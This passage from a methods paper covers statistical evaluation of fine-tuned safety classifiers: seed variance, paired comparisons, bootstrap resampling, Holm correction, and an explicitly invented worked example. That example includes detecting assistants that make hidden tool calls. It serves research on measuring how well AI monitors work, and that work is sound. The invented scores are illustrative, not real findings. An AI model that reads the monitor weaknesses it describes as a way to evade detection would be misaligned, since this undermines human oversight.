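Islam and Surdeanu's comparison of LEG with a plain fine-tuned model shows how little three seeds can establish. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 2.4 points. If both models varied that much, the 95% margin of error for an unpaired difference would be about 5.4 points. Only two of the six differences on unfamiliar sources are larger than that, and both favor LEG. Pairing the seeds would shrink the margin to about 3.8 points if the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.8 across seeds.

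Bouthillier and colleagues propose a different standard, based on how often one method beats the other across pairs of runs. They recommend calling a method better if it probably wins at least 75% of the time and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. By their calculation, testing this reliably takes 29 runs of each method. Few developers could train a large classifier that many times, but comparing single runs is unreliable. In simulations based on their five tasks, single-run comparisons missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements and falsely indicated an improvement in about 10% of cases where there was none.

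### When two methods respond alike to a seed

The correlation is positive when the choices that help one method also help the other. A shared data split is a likely cause. If a seed puts the clearest examples of fraud in the training set and the hardest ones in the test set, both classifiers will probably score lower, so the difference between their scores will change less than either score does.

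Long training runs can stay correlated too. In Sharma's simulation, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. He suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few broad tax regimes the government learns, and that adding a basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. Results from two ways of fine-tuning the same pretrained model might also be correlated, but we can't tell how strongly from an economic simulation.

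The correlation will be near zero if the seed controls unrelated things in the two methods, such as the starting weights of two different architectures. It will also be low if most of the variation comes from something the seed doesn't control, such as the order in which a GPU adds numbers.

Two methods' results can be negatively correlated even when a seed affects both methods in the same way. Suppose one classifier flags too little on a novel category and another flags too much. A data order that ends with many harmful examples might make both flag more often. The first classifier's accuracy would then rise and the second's would fall, so pairing would make the difference in accuracy noisier. Recall at a fixed false positive rate would be less affected, because fixing that rate adjusts for a general shift in the scores.

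The correlation depends on the measure as well as the methods. In one of Sharma's comparisons, the same runs gave a correlation of 0.92 for economic output and 0.68 for wealth inequality. A study of safety classifiers should therefore calculate it separately for familiar data and for each novel category. McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that scores can vary far more on novel data than on familiar data. If so, the novel categories determine how many seeds a study needs.

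Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, object that one seed may affect two methods very differently, so giving both the same seed does not rule out luck as the reason one scores higher. This is a sound objection to a comparison based on one shared seed. With several seeds, however, such an effect is visible because the paired differences vary widely, which makes the interval wide.

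Researchers can therefore use paired seeds without assuming that $\rho$ is high. They can publish every pair of scores with the two standard deviations and the estimated correlation, so readers can see how much the pairing helped. The estimate of $\rho$ will be rough, since with five seeds an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99. The interval for the mean difference doesn't require a separate estimate of $\rho$, but researchers should decide on a paired analysis before seeing the results, because choosing whichever interval is narrower would make the results look more certain than they are.

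### A prompted baseline has no training seed

Let $F_i$ be the fine-tuned model's score on a fixed test set from a novel category under seed $i$, and let $P$ be the prompted baseline's score on the same test, so that the transfer change is $F_i - P$. Because $P$ is the same for every seed, subtracting it doesn't change the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(F_i - P) = \mathrm{Var}(F_i) = \sigma_F^2$$

Listing $P$ beside each seed removes none of the training variation, though it may look like a paired design. Only more training runs can reduce that part of the uncertainty.

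Pairing by seed does help to compare the transfer changes of two trained methods. If $G_i$ is the other method's score under seed $i$, then

$$(F_i - P) - (G_i - P) = F_i - G_i$$

A paired experiment measures the difference between two training methods, so the untrained model's score cancels out. The experiment can therefore show that one method transfers better than another without showing whether either is better than no training. For example, a new method might beat plain fine-tuning by 5 points while both score below the prompted, untrained model.

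Pairing by test item helps in both comparisons. If two models judge the same texts, the texts that both catch or both miss do not contribute to the difference. Suppose there are $m$ harmful texts, of which only the fine-tuned model catches $b$ and only the baseline catches $c$. The difference in recall is $(b-c)/m$, and when it is small its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{m}$$

If two models each have a recall of about 60% on the same 1,000 texts and disagree on 90 of them, the standard error of the difference in recall is about 0.9 points. Testing each model on its own 1,000 texts would raise it to about 2.2 points. This calculation treats the texts as independent, so many versions of the same request should count as one group.

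More test items reduce the uncertainty from the choice of texts, but they do not reduce the uncertainty from training. If $\tau^2$ is the variance between items of the difference in scores, the total for a mean transfer change is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

A test set of 100,000 texts could make the second term tiny, but a study with only one training run would still have all of $\sigma_F^2$ in its result and could not estimate it.

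Sometimes the seed also selects the test items, so the baseline's score changes from seed to seed too. Scoring both models on the same texts for each seed cancels differences in difficulty between test sets, but it does not remove variation in training. Comparing the fine-tuned model's average over many test sets with the baseline's score on one test set would lose this advantage.

Whether the training variation matters depends on the claim. Ferrer and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a fixed, trained system and evaluating the method that produced it. An operator who wants to know whether one finished classifier beats the prompted model only needs to compare the two on suitable texts. A researcher who claims that plain fine-tuning causes transfer losses is making a claim about a method, and needs to repeat the training.

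To evaluate a method, Ferrer and colleagues suggest resampling the test items many times for each seed and pooling the scores into one interval. The interval reflects variation from both seeds and test items, but it describes how much a single training run may vary. It does not narrow with more seeds, so it is less suitable for estimating a method's average effect.

Even a prompted baseline may vary between runs. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 math problems, always choosing the most likely next token instead of sampling. The model was not trained between the two runs, yet 16 answers changed between right and wrong when the server handled 64 requests at once, and 4 changed when it handled one at a time. Small numerical differences have less chance to build up in a classifier that reads the probability of a single token, but its decision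 could still change on texts that score close to the threshold. Running the baseline twice is an easy way to check.

### How large seed effects are

How much the seed matters depends on the size of the difference being measured. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* that the best seed improved a probe's AUROC by 0.011 over the median seed, while changing the probe's architecture improved it by 0.109. A seed effect of 0.011 would hardly matter when comparing architectures that differ by ten times as much, but it could easily change which of two methods scores higher if their AUROCs differ by only 0.01.

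Reporting only the best seed also exaggerates performance. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. Ferrer and colleagues list choosing the seed on the test data as a common evaluation mistake. A developer may still deploy the best of several runs, but should choose it using validation data and measure its performance on separate test data.

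Xu and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers to math problems. They divided the number of problems the model could no longer solve after training by the number it had newly learned to solve. For one training method, this ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across seeds, so the model gained almost two problems for each one it lost under one seed, but lost three for every two it gained under another. Results from a single seed would also have supported the conclusion that training on majority-vote answers did less damage than training on answers checked against the correct solution. The balance between gains and losses can therefore reverse when only the seed changes, although this study did not test classifiers.

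Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) made many such comparisons in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, testing six pretrained models on five brain-recording tasks, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease. For each of the 30 combinations of model and task, they fine-tuned the pretrained model and a copy with random starting weights under five seeds. Both versions required training, so pairing by seed made sense.

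| Test applied to the 30 mean differences | Favors pretraining | Favors random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the mean | 23 | 7 |
| Paired 95% interval excludes zero | 7 | 2 |
| Mean exceeds twice the standard deviation across seeds | 5 | 1 |

Five differences remained after correction for 30 comparisons. Without a correction, about one or two of the 30 intervals would exclude zero by chance even if pretraining had no effect. An average over five seeds can be clearly different from zero without meeting the requirement in the last row, because a 95% interval uses the standard error of the mean, which is smaller than the standard deviation.

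Most of the 23 positive averages are too uncertain individually to show that pretraining helps, but together they suggest that it tends to. If every comparison were an independent coin toss, 23 or more out of 30 would favor pretraining only about 0.3% of the time. The comparisons share models and datasets, so the real evidence is weaker than that figure implies. Similarly, when a safety classifier is tested on many novel categories, the average transfer change may be well established even if it is unclear which categories lost accuracy.

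A single seed could also be misleading. One model's gain on detecting slowed brain activity was −0.060 under one seed but averaged +0.059 over five. Each seed also selected different patients for training and testing on this task, so the difference may reflect the choice of patients as much as the training. Jeon and colleagues recommend that researchers state what each seed varies. On three of their five tasks, the split stayed fixed, so the spread across seeds doesn't include variation from the choice of patients.

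### The pretrained model is also a product of chance

In a typical safety study, fine-tuning runs with different seeds all start from one released model, which came from a single pretraining run. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied how much this matters by pretraining 278 small language models that differed only in their seeds. The models learned from statements about geometric relations between 5,175 cities and never saw the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between lines connecting the cities. In the fine-tuning data, the four cities in each problem were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalization test mixed cities from the two groups.

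The 278 models' losses at the end of pretraining all fell within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, their median accuracy was 89% on the familiar kind of angle problem. On mixed problems, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, where always giving the most common answer would score 10%. Neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on the familiar problems reliably predicted which models would generalize.

To separate the effects of the pretraining seed from those of the fine-tuning seed, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in generalization, but this share is inflated because they had picked the seven models to cover the full range from good to bad. In a second experiment, with 43 randomly chosen pretrained models and ten fine-tuning seeds, the share was 73.6%. The fine-tuning seed mattered most for models near the middle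 of the range. One of these scored from 9% to 31%, depending only on the fine-tuning seed.

This limits what repeated fine-tuning can establish. Let $v$ be the variance of a single result when both seeds vary, and let $r$ be the correlation between runs that share a pretrained model. The variance of an average over $k$ fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model is

$$\frac{v}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,r\,v$$

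Bouthillier and colleagues use the same formula for runs that share any fixed source of randomness. Only the first term shrinks toward zero as $k$ grows. With $r = 0.736$, ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model reduce the variance by about 24%, while single runs from ten independently pretrained models reduce it by 90%. A similar limit applied to the MOOD ensemble, whose five members shared a pretrained model and had highly correlated scores.

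The figure of 73.6% may not apply to safety classifiers, because the models in the main experiments had only six layers and learned an artificial task. Yang and Park also fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two language models each publicly released in ten versions with different pretraining seeds. The task was to combine two learned facts about invented people and places. Accuracy on new combinations ranged from 21% to 32% across versions of the smaller model and from 30% to 54% across versions of the larger one. Those ranges come from one fine-tuning seed per version, and both models are far smaller than most guard models.

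McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 models from one pretrained BERT, and the models still varied widely, so the pretrained model is not always the main source of variation. This is compatible with Yang and Park's result if some pretrained models, like the middling ones in their experiment, can turn out well or badly depending on the fine-tuning run.

For an operator who will deploy one particular pretrained model, repeating the fine-tuning is enough, because the effects of chance in pretraining are already fixed in that model. A claim about plain fine-tuning in general requires applying every method to several pretrained models. The prompted baseline could then be paired too, since it has no fine-tuning seed but shares a pretraining seed with the classifier made from it. If some pretrained models are better at recognizing a novel harm both before and after fine-tuning, subtracting each model's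 prompted score from its fine-tuned score removes part of that variation.

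## A worked measurement of the gain and the loss

The experiment and scores in this section are invented, but a real study would need the same calculations. A team wants to know how plain fine-tuning affects a general language model that it uses as a safety classifier. It compares three versions of the model. P is the prompted baseline, S is the model after plain fine-tuning, and M is the model after some alternative training that should transfer better, such as classification training followed by instruction training.

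### Decisions before training

The team has labeled examples of cyber attacks, weapons, fraud and hate speech. It holds out four other categories: stalking, medical misinformation, extreme flattery and hidden tool calls. It writes a definition of each, then searches the training data for matching examples and removes them. For each held-out category, it collects 500 harmful items and does not run any model on them until all training is finished.

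It also writes down a plan:

- The main result is S's recall minus P's on novel harm, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar harmless messages. The four categories count equally.
- The team picks P's prompt from five candidates, using familiar validation data.
- S and M each get three learning rates to choose from, also on familiar validation data.
- Each run stops at the checkpoint with the lowest classification loss on familiar validation data.
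- Each method gets five seeds, and the team adds no more after seeing the results.

The last rule matters because a team that keeps adding seeds until its interval excludes zero will too often find an effect that isn't there. The ban on tuning with novel data guards against a similar error, because the checkpoint with the best novel recall would have scored best partly by chance.

S and M use the same five seeds. Each seed sets the split between training and validation data, the order of the examples and the starting weights, while the test items stay fixed. The team searches for a learning rate only once per method, a compromise that Bouthillier and colleagues tested. In their experiments, 100 training runs took 1,070 hours with a new search for each run and 21 hours with a single search. Averaging 100 single-search runs that varied only the starting weights was at best about as precise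 as averaging two full runs, in which everything was redone, including the search. When the single-search runs varied everything except the search, averaging 100 of them was as precise as averaging between two and 100 full runs, depending on the task. It therefore helps to let the seed change as much as possible.

### Setting the thresholds

All three classifiers compute a score from the probabilities of the answers 1 and 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using such probabilities where possible because they remove the randomness of sampled answers.

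The team sets aside 10,000 familiar harmless messages for calibration. For each of the eleven classifiers (P and the ten trained models), it finds the threshold that flags 100 of these messages and then keeps that threshold fixed. A shared threshold would be unfair, since training can raise or lower all of a model's scores.

These messages must not come from the test set. Ferrer and colleagues object to measures that choose the threshold on the test data, because an operator can't do this in practice. With a separate calibration set, the measured recall includes any error in placing the threshold. The team uses another 10,000 familiar harmless messages to check the actual false alarm rate at each threshold.

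The size of the calibration set limits how accurate the threshold can be. With 10,000 messages, the true false alarm rate will usually be between about 0.8% and 1.2%. With 2,160, the number of safe test conversations in MOOD, it could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4%.

### The gain and the loss over five seeds

P's recall is 60% on familiar harm and 52% on novel harm. The table gives the invented results for the trained models, in percent.

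| Seed | S, familiar | M, familiar | S, novel | M, novel | M − S, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 89 | 41 | 46 | +5 |
| 2 | 92 | 90 | 47 | 51 | +4 |
| 3 | 89 | 86 | 38 | 44 | +6 |
| 4 | 91 | 89 | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| 5 | 93 | 91 | 44 | 50 | +6 |
| Mean | 91 | 89 | 44 | 49 | +5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

S's average on familiar harm is 91, so the in-distribution gain is 91 − 60 = 31 points. To find the interval, the team first calculates the standard deviation across seeds. The five scores differ from their mean by −1, +1, −2, 0 and +2, and the squares of these differences add up to 10. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of seeds, gives a variance of 2.5. The standard error of the mean is then

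$$\sqrt{\frac{2.5}{5}} = 0.71$$

For five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78. The margin is 2.78 × 0.71 = 2.0 points, so the interval for the gain runs from 29.0 to 33.0.

The same steps give the transfer change. S's average on novel harm is 44, which is 8 points below P. The squared differences from the mean add up to 90, so the variance is 22.5, the standard error is 2.12 and the margin is 5.9. The interval runs from −13.9 to −2.1. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the loss on these test items is unlikely to be due to chance in training.

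Both intervals measure only how much S varies across training seeds, since P has no training seed. The estimate of the loss is much less precise than that of the gain, because S varies three times as much on novel harm. The team would need about 12 seeds to shrink the margin on the loss to 3 points.

M's average on novel harm is 3 points below P's, but the interval for the difference runs from −8.0 to +2.0, so the team can't conclude that M avoids the loss. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching failures of AI agents, reports any interval that contains zero as unresolved, whatever the size of the estimate. To claim that M is about as good as P, the team would have to choose a tolerance beforehand, say 3 points, and find that the whole interval lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, fixing in advance how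 large a difference still counts as equivalent.

### What pairing adds

S and M can be compared seed by seed. Their five differences are 5, 4, 6, 4 and 6, with a mean of 5. The squared distances from this mean add up to 4, so the variance is 1, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}} = 0.45$$

The margin is 2.78 × 0.45 = 1.2 points, and the paired interval runs from 3.8 to 6.2.

If the team ignored the pairing, it would add the two variances:

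$$\sqrt{\frac{22.5}{5} + \frac{16}{5}} = 2.77$$

The multiplier falls to 2.31, but the margin is still 6.4 points, so the unpaired interval runs from −1.4 to 11.4 and includes zero. Both calculations use the same ten training runs, but only the paired one shows that M is better.

Pairing helps this much because the two methods' results have a correlation of 0.99 across seeds. Seed 3 is the worst for both methods and seed 4 is the best. A real team is unlikely to see such close agreement. With the same standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, the paired interval would run from about −0.5 to 10.5.

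The paired interval also assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, which five values can't confirm. A sign-flip test needs only the weaker assumption that, if the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test compares the observed mean with the means from all possible combinations of signs. Five differences have $2^5 = 32$ combinations, and only two of them, all positive and all negative, give a mean as far from zero as the observed 5. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, which is the smallest this test can give with five differences.

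Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes that researchers claim an improvement only if this test gives a p-value below 0.05 and a bootstrap interval, calculated by resampling the paired differences, lies entirely above zero. Du tried this rule with three seeds on two image tasks and a news classification task, and no result met both conditions. None could have, because the smallest possible p-value with three seeds is 0.25. Du expects the rule to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but the calculation above shows that it needs at least six.

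The bootstrap interval has the opposite fault and is too narrow when there are few seeds. For the five differences between M and S, its simplest version runs from 4.2 to 5.8, compared with 3.8 to 6.2 for the interval calculated above. Resampling five numbers can't show how different a sixth might have been. The team would do better to use the ordinary paired interval and publish all five differences. If it also wants a sign-flip test, it should plan for at least six seeds.

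The team can also check its procedure on a comparison with no true difference, by training S with five more seeds and comparing the results with those from the first five. For the same check, Du trained one model twice with the same seed and found a difference of exactly zero. This shows that the training was reproducible, but not how often the procedure would report a false improvement.

### Resampling the test items

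So far, every interval treats the 2,000 harmful test items as fixed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows why this is not enough with an example of two models, one that answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and one that answers 52. Each model gives the same answers every time, so repeating the test would show no variation. But a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5 across sets of questions.

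The team estimates this uncertainty with a paired bootstrap:

1. From each novel category, draw 500 items at random with replacement.
2. Look up the results of P and all five S models on exactly those items.
3. Calculate the change from P to S for each category and average the four.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the standard deviation of the results.

Using the same items for P and S keeps the comparison paired, and drawing 500 items from every category keeps the mix constant. This resampling suits a claim about these four categories. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of leaderboard rankings, uses the same kind of resampling for benchmarks with a fixed mix of sources. The team can also redraw the calibration messages and reset the thresholds each time to include the uncertainty in the thresholds.

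If several items reword the same request, the team has to draw them all as a group, because treating them as independent can make the result look much too precise. Miller calculated standard errors for a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when he treated all the questions as independent and 1.62 points when he grouped the translations. On a reading test with several questions per passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

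Suppose the bootstrap gives a standard error of 1.1 points. The team can combine it with the standard error from the seeds:

$$\sqrt{2.12^2 + 1.1^2} = 2.39$$

If the team keeps the multiplier of 2.78 to be cautious, the interval for the transfer change becomes −14.6 to −1.4. This is only slightly wider than before, so in this example the choice of items matters less than chance in training. The team should still publish both standard errors. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, likewise gives separate intervals for the choice of tasks and for repeated runs, because they measure different sources of uncertainty.

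### What four categories can establish

The loss averages 8 points, but results vary widely by category. The table gives the same invented scores for each category, with intervals that account for variation across both seeds and items.

| Novel category | P | S, seeds 1 to 5 | S, mean | Change | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking | 66 | 70, 73, 69, 75, 73 | 72 | +6 | −0.8 to 12.8 | 0.071 |
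| Medical misinformation | 58 | 51, 58, 49, 60, 52 | 54 | −4 | −12.5 to 4.5 | 0.26 |
| Extreme flattery | 48 | 31, 36, 26, 41, 36 | 34 | −14 | −23.3 to −4.7 | 0.014 |
| Hidden tool calls | 36 | 12, 21, 8, 24, 15 | 16 | −20 | −30.1 to −9.9 | 0.005 |

Testing more categories makes a false positive more likely. If training had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of four p-values would fall below 0.05 about 19% of the time. With 20 categories, this would happen about 64% of the time.

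Holm's method corrects for this. The team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05/1, stopping at the first one above its threshold. The loss on hidden tool calls is significant (0.005 is below 0.0125), and so is the loss on extreme flattery (0.014 is below 0.0167). The gain on stalking is not significant (0.071 is above 0.025), so the procedure stops there, leaving that gain and the loss on medical misinformation unresolved.

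The correction has to cover every category the team tested, including those left out of the main text. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, applies the correction to all comparisons. The package also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. This less strict method may suit screening dozens of categories, where a few false findings do little harm.

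The average needs no such correction, because the team named it in advance as the main result. But the interval from −14.6 to −1.4 applies only to the average of these four categories. A claim that fine-tuning hurts performance on new kinds of harm in general is about categories the team did not test, and the evidence for it is a sample of only four categories.

Their mean is −8, and they differ from it by +14, +4, −6 and −12. The squares add up to 392, so the variance is 392/3 = 130.7. The standard error is

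$$\sqrt{\frac{130.7}{4}} = 5.7$$

With four values, the multiplier is 3.18, so the margin is 18.2 points and the interval runs from about −26 to +10. The average change on other categories could be a large loss or a substantial gain. Psychologists call the mistake of ignoring this uncertainty the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which Herbert Clark described in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies his warning to language models, whose results often do not extend beyond the materials researchers tested.

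More seeds can't solve this problem. In the invented data, even an unlimited number would reduce the margin only from 18.2 to about 18.1 points. A rough division of the total variance shows why.

| Source of uncertainty | Four categories, five seeds | Four categories, ten seeds | Eight categories, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of categories | 31.2 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| Training seeds | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
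| Test items, 2,000 in total | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total variance | 36.9 | 34.7 | 21.2 |

Doubling the number of seeds lowers the total variance by 6%, while doubling the number of categories lowers it by 43%, even with the same number of test items split among them. The total is slightly larger than the variance used to compute the interval of −26 to +10, because it includes the tendency of a seed to raise or lower all four categories together. Including this tendency would widen the interval by about a point at each end.

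Leaderboards for AI agents have a similar problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks. Each model ran in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Most benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, and changing the scaffold often changed the models' ranking. The paper estimates that adding similar tasks, even without limit, would raise the reliability of the rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75.

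A mixed-effects model is more general because it estimates both the average change and how much the change varies between categories, seeds and items. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recommends such models for tests of language models, but no model can estimate the variation between categories well from only four. A test based on ranks or signs has the same problem, since its p-value could not have been below 0.125 even if all four categories had shown a loss. If further categories had the same mean and spread, the team would need 11 categories in total for the simple interval to exclude zero.

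Even 11 categories would represent new harms in general only if the team had a fair way to choose them, and nobody has a complete list of possible harms to draw from. A team that picks categories it expects to be difficult will find larger losses than one that picks at random from a published list, so the team should explain how it chose.

### Harmless items from the new topics

The threshold limits false alarms to 1% on familiar harmless messages, but the rate can be very different on new topics, as it was for the harmless Swahili conversations in MOOD. A classifier that flags everything unfamiliar would have perfect recall on every new category.

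The team therefore collects 2,000 harmless messages, 500 for each new topic, that resemble the harmful ones. For stalking, these might include a novelist asking about a plot or a victim asking how to find a tracking device. For hidden tool calls, they would be transcripts in which the assistant makes similar calls and tells the user about them. The team scores these messages at the frozen thresholds.

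| | P | S |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on novel harm (%) | 52 | 44 |
| False alarms on the new topics, first outcome (%) | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms on the new topics, second outcome (%) | 8 | 1 |

In the first outcome, S catches less harm than P and raises just as many false alarms, so fine-tuning has made the classifier worse on these topics. In the second, S also catches less harm but avoids most of P's false alarms, so the loss may come largely from a shifted threshold, as it did in AutoMonitor-Bench.

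To find out, the team can raise P's threshold until P also flags only 1% of the new harmless messages. If P's recall then falls to 40%, S is the better classifier at equal false alarm rates. This comparison uses the new data to set a threshold, so the team should report it as a diagnosis, separate from the main result. An operator who meets these harms for the first time will still be using the old threshold and will see the full 8-point loss.

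The test needs a fair number of harmless messages. A 1% false alarm rate on 2,000 messages is 20 false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 1.5%. For a single topic with 500 messages, the same rate is only five false alarms.

### Two results before any weighting

The gain measures the change on familiar harm and the transfer change measures the change on novel categories, so the team should report them side by side. S gains 31 points on familiar harm and loses 8 on the four novel categories. M gains 29 and loses 3, though its loss is unresolved. On familiar harm, M is 2 points worse than S, with a paired interval from −2.9 to −1.1.

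An operator who has to choose may combine the two numbers. If a share $q$ of the harmful messages belongs to novel categories like these four, the overall change in recall is

$$(1-q) \times \text{gain} + q \times \text{transfer change}$$

With $q$ at 10%, this gives +27.1 points for S and +25.8 for M, so S looks better. The two are equal when

$$31(1-q) - 8q = 29(1-q) - 3q$$

which gives $q = 2/7$, or about 29%. Above that share M is better than S, and above about 79% S is worse than the untrained model. The choice between S and M therefore depends on a number that differs between operators. It is also hard to estimate, since few people know how much of the harm they receive is of a kind they haven't thought of yet.

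The formula also assumes that every missed message does equal damage. Ferrer and colleagues recommend expected cost instead, which multiplies the rate of each kind of error by how often the error can occur and how much damage it does. An operator who fears hidden tool calls more than hate speech could give them more weight, and could include the false alarms on new topics, but only if the team had published the separate results. A single score of +27.1 for S would not show that it fell from 36% to 16% on hidden tool calls.

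### What to report

A study of this kind should publish

- the pretrained model, the prompt for P, and the procedure for choosing that prompt
- the training categories, the held-out categories, the reason for choosing them, and the result of the search for overlap
- the plan from before training, including the main measure, the stopping rule and the number of seeds, with any later changes
- the number of learning rates and other settings that each method tried, and the data that decided between them
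- everything that the seed changed and everything that stayed fixed
- the number of harmless messages behind each threshold, and the false alarm rate on separate familiar messages
- the in-distribution gain and the transfer change as two numbers, each with its interval
- every seed's score for every method, on familiar data and on each novel category
- the paired differences between trained methods, with their mean, interval and correlation
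- the standard error from test items, with the number of items and of independent groups
- the change on each novel category, corrected for the number of categories tested
- the false alarm rate on harmless messages from the new topics
- whether the claim covers only the tested categories or new categories in general, with an interval that fits the claim
- any weighted total, after the separate results, with the weights and the share of novel harm at which the preferred method changes
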